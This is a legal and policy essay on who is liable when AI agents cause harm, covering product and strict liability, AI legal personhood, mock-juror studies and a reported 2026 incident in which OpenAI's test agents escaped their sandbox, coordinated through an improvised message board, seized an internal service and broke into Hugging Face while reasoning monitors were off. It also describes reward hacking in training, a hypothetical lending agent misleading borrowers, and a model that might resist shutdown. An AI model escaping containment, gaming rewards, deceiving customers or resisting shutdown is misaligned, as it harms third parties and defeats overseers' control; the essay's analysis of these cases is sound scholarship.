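American courts have developed product liability law mostly through individual cases, and they have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

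This distinction matters for chatbots because they do most of their harm through words. The EU directive contains a similar distinction, since it counts software but not information as a product. A false promise by an AI sales agent could fall into either category, because it is information but may also result from a design that rewards sales without checking the agent's claims.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not impose strict liability. The injured person must still establish a claim such as negligence, and the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was also to blame.

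The White House prefers lawsuits to new federal rules, but the law those lawsuits would rely on is unsettled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be. Stanciuc reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that existing law might hold nobody liable, even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful.

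Members of Congress have made several proposals, but none had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, even if nobody identified the specific defect. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized changes, but could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A Senate draft described by Mondaq also includes strict liability and would cover financial and reputational harm.

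Newer proposals focus on agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that at the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is essentially a negligence rule. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Unlike the Hawley–Murphy bill, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

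### What strict liability changes

The difference between these bills matters because negligence and strict liability give companies different incentives, which the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1980.

Suppose a company can put an agent to four uses, each of which would cause other people an average of $100,000 of harm a year. Checking the agent's messages costs $30,000 a year for each use and cuts the average harm from that use to $40,000 a year.

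Under negligence, a court using the Learned Hand test would expect the company to install the check, which costs $30,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm. A company that installs it owes nothing for the remaining $40,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so it also installs the check, which lowers its total cost from $100,000 to $70,000. As long as courts know which precautions are worthwhile, both rules lead the company to take the same care.

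They do not lead to the same amount of deployment:

| Use of the agent | Yearly profit before check and damages | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | $120,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Billing | $90,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Refund disputes | $60,000 | $30,000 | –$10,000 |
| Tax advice | $20,000 | –$10,000 | –$50,000 |

The company gives up only tax advice under negligence, but it gives up refund disputes as well under strict liability. The agent's work on refunds earns the company $30,000 after paying for the check but does $40,000 of harm to others, so if nobody else benefits from it, society is $10,000 better off without it. A negligence rule does not make the company consider that $40,000, because a careful company does not have to pay it.

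Strict liability has another advantage when courts lack good information. A judge can see whether a lender checked its agent's messages, but will find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have tested a model for another month. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide that. The developer has a reason to test for the extra month if it expects the testing to prevent more harm than it costs. This matters especially for AI because, as Axios points out, standards of reasonable safety practice are still emerging.

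### Useful systems, poor companies and missing blame

The most common objection is that strict liability will discourage useful AI. The example assumed that the company's profit included all the benefit from the agent's work. Suppose the agent's work on refund disputes also saves customers $25,000 worth of time that the company can't charge for. The total benefit is then $85,000, and the check and the remaining harm cost $70,000, so society gains $15,000. Under strict liability the company would still give up this work, because it would pay the full $70,000 and earn only $60,000.

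The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the use. A medical assistant may do a lot of good that its maker can't charge for, whereas an agent that pushes loans probably does less. Negligence also protects harmful uses along with useful ones, leaving injured people to bear the losses. As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply strict liability only to developers of the most powerful systems, and only for catastrophic harm. Calo defends negligence on different grounds, arguing that it can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

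Another problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the $100,000 of average yearly harm comes from a 0.25% chance each year of a $40 million disaster, and the check reduces that chance to 0.1%. A company with only $10 million would pay at most $10 million in damages, so its expected damages are $25,000 a year without the check and $10,000 with it. Since the check costs $30,000, the company would save money by skipping it. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, because $25,000 in expected damages is still less than the cost of the check.

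The usual remedy for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance, which gives an insurer with enough money a reason to check the company's precautions. But insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest AI risks because they have little experience to base prices on. Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, so that a company pays something for the larger risk while it still can. Under the EU directive, member states can also set up compensation funds for victims whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent. Those funds help victims but do little for safety unless riskier companies pay more into them. Making the richer company in the supply chain jointly liable would also help.

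The last objection is moral. A company that tested a model thoroughly and was unlucky pays the same as one that ignored its testers, and an award of damages without fault does not establish that either did wrong, which matters to many victims. But the state can still prosecute the reckless company, and a court can add punitive damages once someone has proved fault, while victims receive compensation without waiting for that proof.

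The rule in *New York Central* has the opposite problem, since it allows a company to be convicted without proof that the company itself did anything wrong. US prosecutors soften the rule by considering the quality of a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges. But this means that prosecutors make the moral judgment, often in private settlements. Extending the rule to software would make the problem worse, because a company might then be convicted when no person was guilty. Liability without fault is therefore much easier to defend as a way to compensate people than as a way to punish companies.

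### The verdict on the lending agent

Current US criminal law can hold the lender responsible for its employees' crimes, but that does not make it guilty of fraud here, because neither the clerk nor the product manager committed fraud and the agent is not an employee. The result could change under Diamantis's proposal. Because the lender controls the agent and benefits from its work, a court would ask what it would infer about a human salesperson who told 400 customers that the fee was refundable. If the agent answered correctly when asked a neutral question about the fee but called it refundable when selling loans, the lender could be guilty of fraud even though none of its staff was dishonest. If the agent had never had access to the fee terms, its statements would look like an honest mistake, and the lender would not be guilty.

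The customers can't recover under the EU product liability directive, even if the agent was plainly defective, because they lost $200,000 but suffered no injury and no damage to their property or data. American courts also often reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. The Senate draft that covers financial harm might help the customers if Congress passed it.

The lender would probably still have to pay in a civil case. According to Slaughter and May, an English court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own. The customers could then argue that the lender was careless to remove the check on outgoing messages. If the agent's promise became part of their contracts, they might not need to show carelessness, because a company that breaks a contract normally has to pay even if it was not at fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered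 Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In California, AB 316 would prevent the lender from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own.

The developer is in a better position. It made no promise to the customers and has no contract with them, and it is not liable to them under the product directive because their loss is purely financial. The customers could try to sue it for negligence over what its testers saw, but courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for financial loss against a company that had no dealings with the victim. A strict liability rule for developers, like the one in Trahan's draft, could change that if it covered financial loss. The developer would then have had a strong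 reason to fix the model or warn the lender before the first loan.

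## Can the AI system itself bear responsibility?

If a human salesperson told 400 borrowers that a fee was refundable when it wasn't, the borrowers could sue her, and prosecutors could charge her if she had lied. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. Some lawyers and philosophers think it could become one, as companies did long ago. Others reply that a legal person with no money and nothing to lose would mainly protect the companies behind it. Ordinary people are also divided, and in a recent experiment more than a third of participants put some of the blame on the machine.

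### Acting, deserving blame and paying

Philosophers usually call something an agent if it has some picture of how things are and uses it to pursue goals. A dog that steals food qualifies. To deserve blame, an agent must also be able to tell right from wrong and control what it does. Paying compensation requires only money or an insurer, and a court with the power to collect. In some maritime cases, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for a collision, though nobody thinks the ship deserves blame.

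| | Acts on goals? | Can deserve blame? | Can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Yes | Yes | As far as her savings go |
| Guard dog | Yes | No | No |
| Ship | No | No | Yes, through its sale |
| Large company | Many philosophers think so | Disputed | Yes |
| Lending agent | Arguably | Disputed | No |

Showing that AI systems are agents therefore settles nothing about who should compensate their victims.

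### The case for holding an AI responsible

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability. Under the first, perpetration via another, the AI is an innocent tool, like a child whom an adult sends to commit a crime, and the programmer or user is guilty. Under the second, natural probable consequence, programmers or users who did not intend a crime can still be guilty if the offense was a natural and probable result of what they did. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, which explains the three models, compares this one to criminal negligence in Australia. Under the third, direct liability, the AI itself is the offender, whether or not a human is also guilty.

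Hallevy argues that an AI system can be directly liable because anything that satisfies both the act and the mental element of an offense has committed it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reports that he sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting companies and convicting AI systems. But the criminal law has never convicted everyone who satisfies both elements. In most countries, a six-year-old who takes a toy, knowing that it belongs to someone else and meaning to keep it, is too young to be guilty of theft.

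In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List begins with groups, as he did in his earlier work with Philip Pettit. Economists explain a firm's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and aims of its own. List thinks they cannot do without this, and he takes that as good, though provisional, evidence that the firm really is an agent. The same reasoning applies to an AI system if people can make sense of its behavior only in terms of its goals. List also suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

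List adds three conditions for an agent to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information those judgments require, and control its choices. He thinks a well-organized company can meet these conditions, since it has procedures for deciding what is permissible and outsiders can argue with it about its conduct. He sees no reason in principle why software could not meet them too, although he did not think existing systems did.

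Some of List's readers will object that people build and run AI systems, so responsibility must always lead back to people. List answers that parents do much to shape their children, but nobody normally blames them for what the children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators are responsible for their own part in what an AI system does, but their shares may not add up to all of the responsibility. The comparison with parents seems weak for a commercial agent, because the lender writes its agent's instructions and can switch it off at any time, while parents have no such control over an adult child.

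List's conditions are also harder to apply now than when he wrote. A current language model can explain quite well why it is wrong to mislead a borrower, but it is doubtful whether that judgment governs its conduct. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, models sometimes denied customers what the models could identify as owed. We blame people who do this, but we assume they could have acted on their better judgment, and it is not clear what that assumption would mean for a model.

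A different argument does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend describes Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder's theory that guilt is something society attributes to people rather than a fact about free will. If people came to expect robots to obey norms, and felt that a robot's crime had damaged a norm, it could make sense to convict the robot. Weigend admits that nobody can disprove such a prediction, but he finds it unlikely. The theory also seems to make a machine's guilt depend partly on how well its makers persuade people to treat it as an equal.

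### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) focused more on who pays. The Parliament noted that existing law could not hold robots themselves liable, and that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to regard it as a simple tool. It asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in List). The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, so a software-only agent might not have qualified.

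The Commission did not take up the idea. Weigend notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied mainly on regulating products and on the responsibility of manufacturers and users. By then the Parliament had changed its mind, stating in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

List still thinks that legal personhood for AI could be justified one day, but only if it serves the interests of people and other beings that matter in themselves. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it teach, not because it has feelings to protect. He suspects that personhood for AI does not yet meet that standard.

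More immediately, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to bear responsibility and has the assets or insurance to pay. Where a responsible AI is unrealistic, he would accept strict liability for owners or operators. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to someone fills a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold them responsible. Strict liability seems to meet this condition, because the operator chose to use the system and profits from it.

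### Is there a responsibility gap?

Much of the interest in holding AI responsible comes from a fear that otherwise nobody will be. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. An officer who sends out such a weapon may have no control over what it attacks, and nobody can punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using it would be unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer who takes the blame.

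In 2016, John Danaher described a narrower problem he called the retribution gap. An insurer can compensate people harmed by a robot, but many people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. If no human deserves punishment and the robot is not an appropriate thing to punish, that desire has no proper target. Danaher feared that people would then look for scapegoats or lose trust in the legal system.

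Other philosophers deny there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on a change, and that at least some of them still have a target when new technology is involved. A simpler reply is that a company that releases a system it cannot predict has chosen to take a risk and can answer for that choice. Even List, who believes gaps are possible, doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

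This reply is convincing when the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular incident was not. Anyone who deploys a language model to talk to customers knows that it may invent facts. The reply is weaker when careful testing could not have revealed the behavior, but even then it is hard to say what is missing. If no person lied to the borrowers, punishing nobody for lying is not unjust. A borrower who lost $500 does have a complaint, and strict liability can deal with it without blaming anyone. The remaining problem is mostly Danaher's, and his warning about scapegoats deserves attention because blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator.

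### What would punishing an AI achieve?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against recognizing electronic persons in 2017. They said the law had already had bad experiences with legal persons that nobody could hold to account. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, through which more than 20 governments supported the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed its creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held that the creditors could not collect from the governments, because the Council was a separate legal person.

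A lender could use an electronic person in the same way. Suppose it registers its agent as one and gives it $50,000 to cover claims. If the agent alone is liable for the 400 borrowers' $200,000 loss, each borrower receives $125 instead of $500, and the lender keeps its profits from the loans. List replies that making a company a legal person doesn't excuse its directors from their own wrongdoing, so an electronic person need not excuse the people behind it either. List is right about wrongdoing, but company law normally protects shareholders from the company's debts. An electronic person would harm victims unless the companies behind it remain liable for what it cannot pay, and if they do, it adds little.

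Weigend thinks the comparison with companies also fails for punishment. A company can make decisions through its managers, fear another fine, compensate its victims and improve how it operates. A robot can do none of these things, although engineers can retrain it. Bar News adds that a fine does little to something that owns no property, and that destroying a machine is little punishment if it has no will to live.

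DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why retraining differs from punishment. A human operator knows before she acts that she may lose her job for misconduct. A model may predict the consequences of an action well, but it has no career to protect. Developers could try to give a model an interest in its own survival so that punishment would work on it. DeBardeleben points out that this would not be worthwhile, because such a model might then resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

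It isn't even clear what a court would be punishing. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, with different instructions for each customer. If the lender's agent deserves punishment, the offender might be the underlying model, the model together with the lender's instructions, or the individual copies that spoke to borrowers. Shutting down the underlying model would also penalize hospitals and schools that use it without trouble.

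Abbott and Sarch take the idea more seriously than most of its critics. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market. Swiss police seized it in 2015 after it bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and later returned everything except the ecstasy. The artists had deliberately sent the program to that market, so it was easy to identify a responsible human. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that shops for college dorms, learns to look for bargains on other websites, and buys ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

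They call a case like this a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal guilt. They think punishing the AI could do some good even here. It would express society's condemnation of the harm, and the prospect of losing a valuable system could make developers and owners more careful. They also argue that the law could attribute a guilty mind to an AI without contradicting itself, since it already does something similar for companies.

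They reject the proposal because of its drawbacks, which include confusion about what punishment means, harm to innocent people, and pressure to give rights to anything the law can punish. They argue that modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, would bring substantially the same benefits. Their conclusion seems right, particularly about deterrence. If the purpose of punishing an AI is to make its developer more careful, the state can fine the developer instead.

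### Moffatt v. Air Canada and current law

In a 2024 case, Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was itself responsible for the wrong advice it gave a customer. Jake Moffatt booked his flights in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot had told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out reductions after the trip.

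The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also refused to blame Moffatt for not checking the other page, because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

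The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent because it does not bind other courts and the airline had barely explained its argument. But legislators have mostly taken the same position. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce likewise treats AI as having no legal personality in England, and California's AB 316 stops companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. These rules keep liability from falling on the AI itself, but they do not determine which human or company is liable.

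### Where the blame goes when the machine cannot take it

Jurors may still think that the machine is partly at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors act on that belief in an experiment with 199 Americans, recruited online to serve as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim had lost $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it frees up space by deleting data from a neighbor's electronics store. The other cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that ended in kidney damage, and a chatbot that revealed an unpublished novel. In every case, the company that deployed the AI had also developed it.

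Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money and could change their answers once more.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did so more often in the two cases where the company's product had contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of verdicts) than in the two where it hadn't (10% and 16%). Some gave the AI a small share because they thought it depended on its company. Another gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the store's data and assigned no separate fault to the company, because the company "wasn't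 directly involved in the deletion".

In the second phase the AI's share often went to the user or the victim. How often depends on what one thinks should have happened to it. Three participants gave identical first answers in the case of the leaked novel, with 15% for the AI, but then divided the fault quite differently:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
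| One gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| One raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| One shifted blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should take over the AI's whole share of the blame, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) moved blame away from the company. This measure counts even a participant who raised every share in proportion as having done so. If every share should instead grow in proportion, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%). The researchers excluded two verdicts from this second count because those verdicts had put all the fault on the AI, which left no proportions to preserve.

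Both measures are defensible. The higher figure fits the view that a company should answer for its AI as it does for its staff, because an employer takes on an employee's whole share. The lower figure fits the usual practice of US courts, which divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay among the other defendants in proportion to their own shares. The lower figure is also better evidence that people actively shift blame, because rescaling alone cannot explain it. However, the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

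The shift can cost a victim money, because courts in most US states reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault. The participant in the last row of the table raised that share from 10% to 25%, which would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

In the last phase, telling some participants about a rule under which a small change in the percentages could greatly change what the victim received made little difference. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard of such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to get a victim paid, and they recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users. That would help when the blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 verdicts in which it moved only to the victim.

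### How people judge users, AI and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, looked at an earlier step, which is how people decide who caused the harm. In five studies, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they did not have to take blame from one party in order to give it to another. One of the studies varied how much the AI decided for itself:

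| What the AI did | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the user's order to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Chose hacking as a way to make money for the user | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The big change came when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. However, participants did not treat the AI as the equal of a person. When the researchers swapped the roles, with an AI asking for money and a human deciding to hack the banks, participants rated the human above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30.

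Another study added the developer, which had either skipped its security tests or released the AI after tests showed it could attack banks. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and judged it about the same in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description cut the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Describing a system in more detail may therefore make the people around it look less important.

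These results are better evidence of people's intuitions than of how juries would decide. The participants read short descriptions in which the facts were already settled, and they decided alone, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers or debating with other jurors. Those in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey dropped out. A real verdict form would not list the AI, so jurors might never give it a share of responsibility that they later have to reassign. Civil courts in England, Australia and most of the EU rarely or never use juries. The experiments do show that telling people an AI cannot be at fault does not ensure that they will hold the company responsible instead.

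### The verdict on the lending agent

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the lender's agent could be guilty of fraud if it had the correct fee terms and misstated them to sell loans. Its guilt is more doubtful under List's conditions, because the lender had instructed it to raise loan uptake and it may have had little control over how it weighed that goal against telling the truth. In either case, a conviction would achieve very little, because the agent has no money to compensate the 400 customers and the lender could replace it with another copy of the same model the next day.

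Under current law the agent cannot be a defendant, and *Moffatt* suggests that the lender would fail if it argued that the agent should answer for its own promises. But the customers could still recover less if a juror privately assigns some of the blame to the agent. Suppose they sue the lender for negligence in the United States, and a juror thinks that the lender is 50% to blame, the agent 30%, and the customers 20% because they did not read the loan terms. If the juror adds the agent's share to the lender's, the customers recover $160,000 of their $200,000. If the juror divides the agent's share between the lender and the customers in proportion to their own shares, the customers recover about $143,000. If the juror decides that people who trust a chatbot are responsible for the result, and adds the agent's whole share to the customers', they recover at most $100,000. A judge could reduce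 this risk by telling the jury at the start that the agent's statements count as the lender's own.

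## Must anyone in charge have known? The Hugging Face intrusion

A company cannot pass the blame to its AI model, but it can say that nobody in charge knew what the model was doing. The theories differ on whether that is an excuse, and a recent case is a good test of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI models when the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

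OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, so it was both developer and deployer. No customer or outside user had set the task. This makes the case simpler than most, because the question of fault concerns only one company.

### Who knew what

OpenAI published a technical report in August, along with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

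| Date | Who | What they saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Traced a security alert to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
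| July 7 | Unnamed staff | Resumed the hacking tests after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | Security staff | Investigated a new alert and connected it to the intrusion |

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on July 5 and did not see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's summary does not name those leaders or whoever approved the restart. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

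Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behavior independently, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their review can't confirm what the staff knew in May and June. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it writes that they "should have", which is much closer to admitting negligence.

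OpenAI had also deliberately run the models without the protections that customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. It already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's ordinary setup cut the models' tendency to attack outside their task by a factor of more than 100.

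Training had made matters worse. Some tasks were broken or impossible as set, and models sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits. One received full credit for copying the answer it was supposed to work out. Such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. OpenAI says it identified this pattern only when it reviewed old records after the intrusion.

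### The same facts under each theory

Identification is the theory most favorable to OpenAI. Suppose the case had arisen in the UK, where section 250 had been in force for just over a week when the tests resumed. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic hacking offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorized access. A leader in charge of incident response might well count as a senior manager, but nothing suggests that any leader intended the models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

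This result depends less on the leaders' ignorance than it might seem. A leader who understood everything and still restarted the tests would have taken a serious risk, but she would not have intended an intrusion unless she wanted one, though English juries may also infer intent if she saw one as virtually certain. Her understanding would matter for a crime of recklessness, and there OpenAI would benefit under identification because what the team saw in May did not reach the people making decisions in July.

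Aggregation would remove that reward. The team in May knew agents had reached the internet, the on-call staff in June knew a hacking test was involved, and the responders in July knew agents could take over an internal service. The people who set up the tests knew the usual safeguards were off. All of them worked for OpenAI, so a US court could combine what they knew and treat the company as knowing, by July 7, that models built to hack had already escaped their limits more than once.

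That is damaging for a company to have known, but it is knowledge of a danger, not of the attack on Hugging Face. A court could find that OpenAI knew of the attack itself only by counting the company's computer records as knowledge, as Diamantis proposes. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions against Hugging Face were arguably unauthorized, so the records described the intrusion as it happened, but nobody was reading them. It seems fairer to ask why nobody read them than to treat OpenAI as having read millions of pages of model output.

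Asking why nobody was reading the records means judging how OpenAI was organized, and the case against the company is strongest on that basis. A warning from one team did not reach the leaders who needed it. The company had monitors but did not use them on its riskiest tests. On July 5 and 6 it repaired the weaknesses that the agents had used, then let the tests resume before its leaders understood how the agents had been behaving. These are all facts about the company's procedures, and they can be established without finding a leader who knew.

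OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules were not clear enough, but American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

It is harder to say what kind of fault this was. Under Bant's theory, a company intends what its system needs in order to work as designed. OpenAI's tests did not need an attack on Hugging Face, and cheating spoiled them, because they were supposed to measure whether the models could solve the problems themselves. The rewards in training look worse, like a bonus scheme that pays salespeople for lying, and Bucy would count them as evidence of the company's ethos. But a company with such a scheme has tolerated the lying only if it knew what its bonuses encouraged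 and kept paying them. By its own account, OpenAI found out later what its rewards had encouraged, which would make it careless.

Fisse and Braithwaite would look at how the company reacted. After July 20, OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the main model and paused some training. This was a serious response, but OpenAI already had reason to react on July 5 because of the takeover of its internal service. Its first response dealt more with the security flaw than with the agents' conduct. After the 2025 flattery update, OpenAI had promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, but this didn't help because the main model in the intrusion was for internal research only.

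OpenAI's best defense is that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight. It had tested the sandbox, the closed environment in which the models ran, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. This defense is good for May but weaker for July. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that a May paper on ExploitGym, co-written by OpenAI researchers, had described agents straying from their assigned targets. GPT-5.5 solved 210 of the problems, but 90 of those solutions didn't count because it had used a different weakness from the assigned one. Using the wrong weakness in a test is very different from attacking another company, so the paper alone proves little. There is much stronger evidence that the danger was foreseeable in what OpenAI's own staff saw over the following weeks.

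Under strict liability, it would not matter what anyone knew. But the EU's product liability directive does not cover a company's losses, and the American rule that holds companies liable for their employees' crimes still requires a guilty employee.

So a company can be negligent even if none of its leaders knew of the danger. But it is much more doubtful that a company can be guilty of hacking if nobody in it meant to hack.

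### Intent under the computer crime statute

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet, and lets victims sue as well as prosecutors bring charges. As Alston & Bird (2026) observes, a human being who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime under it. The offenses most relevant here differ in what the defendant must do on purpose:

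| Offense | What the defendant must do on purpose | What else the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Access a computer without authorization | The defendant obtained information |
| Computer fraud | Access it in order to defraud | The fraud gained something of value |
| Deliberate damage | Send a program or command, and cause damage with it | The defendant had no authorization to cause the damage |
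| Reckless damage | Access it without authorization | The defendant recklessly caused damage |
| Damage and loss | Access it without authorization | Damage and loss resulted, even if the defendant was not reckless |

A court would first have to decide who accessed Hugging Face's computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a similar question in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to mean a person, not a software tool. They found that the users had probably accessed Amazon, because the agent acted on their orders and communicated with Amazon through their computers.

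The ruling was preliminary, and the judges left open how they would treat a more autonomous agent or one that contacted a website directly. OpenAI's agents were more autonomous and under OpenAI's control, and there was no outside user a court could attribute the access to. Prosecutors therefore have a reasonable argument that if anyone accessed Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI did.

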